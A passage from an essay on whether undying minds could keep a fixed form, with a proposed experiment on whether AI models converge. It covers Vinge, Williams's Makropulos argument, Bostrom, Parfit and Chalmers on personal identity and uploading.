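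Internet data can't be used to test whether models converge without shared data, because people online quote and copy one another. Researchers could instead generate artificial worlds, each with its own events and invented language, and train a separate group of models in each. The groups would also need different types of network and different training methods, since using the same methods everywhere could make the models similar even without shared data.

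Models trained in worlds with the same physical laws might become alike only because they had learned those laws, so some worlds should have different laws. If models from very different worlds still developed the same ways of remembering and planning, that would be good evidence that some designs are better almost everywhere. To test whether goals also converge, researchers could train some groups of models to pursue goals opposite to those of other groups, then check whether the goals became more similar as the models became more capable.

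With present budgets, only small models could go through all this. Even if they stayed different from one another, much more capable models might still converge.

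## Whether an undying mind could keep one form

Anyone who hopes that death will end and that minds will settle into a final form has to explain how someone could live forever without changing. Vinge doubted this was possible. In his 1993 paper, he wrote that a mind whose capacity never grew would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". He thought a mind would have to keep growing to live indefinitely, but wondered how much fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with the person it had started as.

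He applied the same reasoning to himself in the Wired interview *Singular Visionary*. He dreamed of being much cleverer and living forever, but he thought it would be strange to want 10,000 years with a mind of human capacity, because people don't have enough depth to use the time. He also asked whether someone who became twice the person they were would still be the same person.

The problem would affect few people if medicine only ended ageing, because accidents and other causes would still kill most people within 3,000 years. It matters much more for the stronger claims that death would become rare or end entirely.

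### Counting the states of a mind

A memory of N bits can be in 2^N different states. If a mind with that memory receives nothing from outside, and each state fully determines the next, it must return to an earlier state within 2^N steps and then repeat the same sequence forever. With three bits, it has eight possible states and starts repeating by the eighth step.

A brain has far more possible states. If it stores 10¹⁵ bits, a rough guess from the number of connections between its neurons, the number of possible states has about 300 trillion digits. The brain could start repeating states long before it had gone through them all. If the rule linking each state to the next were chosen at random, the number of steps before the first repeat would typically be about the square root of the number of states, which still has about 150 trillion digits.

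Even a tiny memory can go for an extremely long time without exactly repeating a state. A mind that passed through 1,000 different states a second for 10⁵⁰ years would need about 3 × 10⁶⁰ states, which 201 bits can provide. That is about as many bits as in 25 characters of text. Vinge's figure of a few thousand years therefore can't come from counting states.

Avoiding exact repetition would do little to keep a mind's life from being repetitive. A mind could relive the same day forever while a counter in its memory went up by one each time. None of its states would recur, but its life would still be what Vinge meant by a tape loop.

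A mind that literally lives forever can keep reaching new states only if its memory grows without limit. The growth can be very slow. One extra bit each time the mind's age doubles is enough, much as a slowly growing number of backup copies is enough for survival. New information from outside can keep a mind with a fixed memory from repeating its states in the same order, but the mind would still return to old states.

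An undying mind with limited memory would eventually have to forget. If it can hold 100 years of detailed memories, by the age of 10,000 it will have lost at least 99% of its past. Forgetting would let it enjoy a favourite novel as if for the first time, but would also weaken its connection with the person who first read the book.

### Running out of things to live for

A person could run out of experiences that still matter to them long before they ran out of possible states. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos case* (1973) that this would happen to anyone who lived forever, and that it is therefore good that we die. In his example, taken from a play by Karel Čapek, Elina Makropulos took an elixir of life at 42 and is now 342. Everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

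The argument has four steps:

1. Some desires give people a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Williams called these categorical desires. Wanting to avoid toothache is different, because it matters only to someone who is going to be alive anyway.
2. A person's character limits which categorical desires they can have.
3. Given endless time, someone whose character stays the same will satisfy all these desires or lose interest in them.
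4. If their character changes enough to produce new ones, the later life no longer serves the aims they have now, so they have no reason now to want it.

This resembles Vinge's problem, but it concerns desires rather than mental capacity. Hauskeller (2021) writes in *When Death Comes Too Late* that most critics have rejected Williams's argument. The philosopher John Martin Fischer, for example, replied that people don't tire of many pleasures, such as music, good food and friendship, if they leave enough time between them. Tsuruta also concludes in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* that an immortal life can be desirable.

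The third step also assumes that people use up their aims faster than they find new ones. Suppose someone has 200 projects that take ten years each, enough for 2,000 years. If each finished project leads to m new ones on average, the total is 200/(1 − m) projects. With m = 0.5 they last 4,000 years, and with m = 0.9 they last 20,000. If m stays at 1 or above, they never run out. Vinge in effect claims that m eventually falls below 1 for a mind that doesn't grow. That is plausible, since the remaining questions might become too hard for it, but nobody has measured m even for ordinary lives.

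Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, cites a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries in which satisfaction with life rose slightly between people's twenties and eighties. This is encouraging because it suggests that people don't grow steadily tired of life as they age, but they still might if they lived for 8,000 years.

People's stated wishes are also a poor guide. In another survey that Bostrom cites, only 27% wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64% said yes when asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and giving up alcohol.

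A. G. Gorman defends a weaker version of Williams's conclusion. He argues that people with special psychological features might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This is a strong argument against accepting irreversible immortality. It has less force if people can stop living when they like, and Bostrom points out that people could be able to live for a very long time and still be able to die at any age they choose.

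If people choose to die, death hasn't ended. Someone with a constant 1% chance per century of choosing to die would live for 10,000 years on average, even if every other cause of death were gone. To have any chance of living forever, a person would need that risk, like every other risk of death, to shrink quickly enough over time.

### How much a person can change

Bostrom accepts that a very long life would become static or repetitive without mental growth. He thinks there would be plenty of room for growth, because posthumans could have many thoughts and feelings that people can't. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley and has no reason to suppose that everything valuable lies inside it. He also accepts that some posthuman lives would be wretched, so the large range of unexplored ways to live is only a reason to look for good ones.

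He also argues that someone could become posthuman and remain the same person. If an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs turned into the composer Joseph Haydn, he would lose his memories, goals and personality, so Bloggs might no longer exist. Someone who became posthuman could keep all of these. Bostrom thinks the case for survival is strongest under these conditions:

- The person gains or improves abilities without losing old ones, and can still use the old ones from time to time.
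- The change is gradual, and the person freely and competently chooses each step.
- The person keeps their memories and many of their basic desires, as well as many of their relationships.
- The change fits the story the person tells about their own life.

He mainly compares becoming posthuman to growing up. Adults differ enormously from the babies they were, yet nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune for a child. He argues that a standard of identity strict enough to mean no one could survive becoming posthuman would also mean no child survives becoming an adult.

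The comparison works well for a single large change. It is less convincing for endless growth, because childhood ends after about 20 years and babies have no long-term plans to lose. Suppose a mind doubled its memories and abilities every century and lost nothing. The original person would make up about a thousandth of it after 1,000 years, and about one part in 10¹⁵ after 5,000 years. Each doubling could meet all of Bostrom's conditions, but the result might have about as little in common with the original person as that person has with one of their own cells.

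The bioethicist Walter Glannon argued that a life of more than about 200 years would be undesirable, because the later person would not remember the earlier one or share any plans with them. Bostrom replied that he can easily imagine projects that take several centuries, that old people often remember their youth well, and that technology might improve memory.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Two stages of a life are connected if there are direct links between them, such as a memory or an intention. They are continuous if a chain of overlapping links joins them, even if no single link runs the whole way. Suppose a random 1% of a person's memories, aims and traits is replaced each year.

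| Years | Share of the original that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

If continuity is enough for survival, the same person is still alive after 1,000 years because the chain of connections never breaks, but if survival requires direct connections, the person has gradually ceased to exist, with no identifiable day of death. Parfit thought that both relations matter, and that a person might reasonably care less about a distant future self because few direct connections remain.

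### Whether an upload is the same person

Uploading adds another difficulty, because a mind that runs on a computer can exist in several copies. Chalmers discussed this in his 2010 article on the intelligence explosion, and first asked whether an upload would be conscious at all. He considered an operation like Moravec's, in which circuits gradually replace neurons. The person would behave just as before, so if their consciousness faded, they would still insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers found that very hard to believe, and concluded that consciousness would probably remain throughout. Someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious would disagree, and the argument also assumes that a circuit can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does.

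A conscious upload might still be somebody else. Chalmers set out an argument for each answer:

- **Copying.** A machine scans Dave's brain without harming it and starts a digital Dave. The original Dave is still there, so the digital one seems to be a different person. If so, it is hard to see why destroying the original should turn the copy into Dave.
- **Gradual replacement.** Engineers replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. Losing 1% doesn't seem to end anybody's life, so Dave survives each step and is fully digital after the last. If he survives a process that takes years, he should also survive one that takes hours or seconds, and perhaps one that happens all at once.

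The first argument implies that instant destructive uploading kills Dave, and the second implies that he survives it, so at least one must be wrong. Chalmers leaned towards the view that Dave survives, but said he would hesitate before undergoing the procedure himself. He was reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading.

Other philosophers are also divided over a similar case, a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, about 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% towards the view that the person dies. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues that the identity problems uploading raises are no harder or easier than the ones philosophers already discuss in cases where a person moves to a new body.

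The claim that backups could make death rare assumes that a copy would preserve the person. Someone who trusts only gradual uploading could move into a computer but couldn't rely on a backup, since restoring one means starting a copy after the original has gone. They might instead run on several synchronized computers, so that losing one would be like losing a small part of a brain. But the computers would have to be close together to stay synchronized, so a single disaster could destroy them all.

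Parfit's view makes backups more attractive. He imagined a surgeon putting each half of someone's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with the original person's memories and character. They can't both be the original, because they are two people. Yet Parfit thought the outcome would be about as good as ordinary survival, and concluded that these psychological links matter more than identity. A restored backup would have nearly all of those links, whether or not it was the same person.

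*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* uses Parfit's reasoning against people who hope to become posthuman. They say they could survive uploading because a person is just a pattern. But according to Parfit, personal survival matters only on the ordinary view of personal identity, which they have rejected, so they seem to lose either their reason for wanting to become posthuman or their reason for thinking it possible. They can answer that the psychological links between their present and future selves are worth preserving for their own sake. That is a good reason to want a backup made yesterday, but a weaker reason to want a posthuman future thousands of years away, when few of those links might be left.

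### Which versions can both be true

Many of the people who most want to end death don't want a final form. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More complains that critics confuse continual improvement, "a process of perpetual change", with final perfection, "a state of stasis". He coined the word "extropia" for a society that keeps moving towards goals it never reaches. The Rational Argumentator's *Principles of Extropy* puts an open-ended lifespan and the removal of limits to further development under the same heading, "Perpetual Progress". In a later talk, *Apotheosis and Perpetual Progress*, More recalls that the principle was originally about boundless expansion, until people said it sounded like a plan to pave over the universe.

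More's principle shows that someone can consistently want endless life and reject a final form. Because the principle is an ideal, it can't show that progress will never end. Whether someone could live forever and also reach a final form depends on what about them becomes final.

| What becomes final | Could a person live forever? |
|---|---|
| The basic design of the mind | Yes, if its memory can keep growing |
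| Its goals | Yes, if the goals never run out |
| The laws and institutions around it | Yes, if they leave people free to change |
| Everything about the mind, including its memories | Only as a loop or a frozen state |
| One complete mind, identical for everyone | Not as a separate person |

The first row fits Yampolskiy's theory if his shortest program is only a method of thinking and each mind can keep adding new knowledge, as a library can keep the same catalogue system forever while buying new books. In the second row, an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will always have more to calculate, while one whose goal is to count the sand on a beach may finish. A person whose goals never changed could face Williams's problem unless those goals kept giving them new things to care about.

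The mind in the fourth row might never stop running, and in that sense it would be immortal. But hardly anyone who hopes to escape death wants to be frozen, with no further experiences, or to loop through the same ones.

The last row rules out personal immortality on the ordinary view of identity. Suppose Alice and Bob both change until their memories, goals and designs are the same, and then merge into one mind. That mind can't be both of them, since Alice and Bob were different people. Someone who follows Parfit might still count the merger as partial survival if the mind kept enough from each. If 8 billion people merged, each could contribute only a tiny share unless the mind was big enough to hold all their memories.

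Two minds could stop being recognisably themselves even without merging. If Alice and Bob became exact duplicates in separate computers, both minds would still be running, but no one could tell from either mind which had once been Alice. To remain recognisable, they would have to keep some of their differences, and a shared final form that covered the whole mind would remove those differences.
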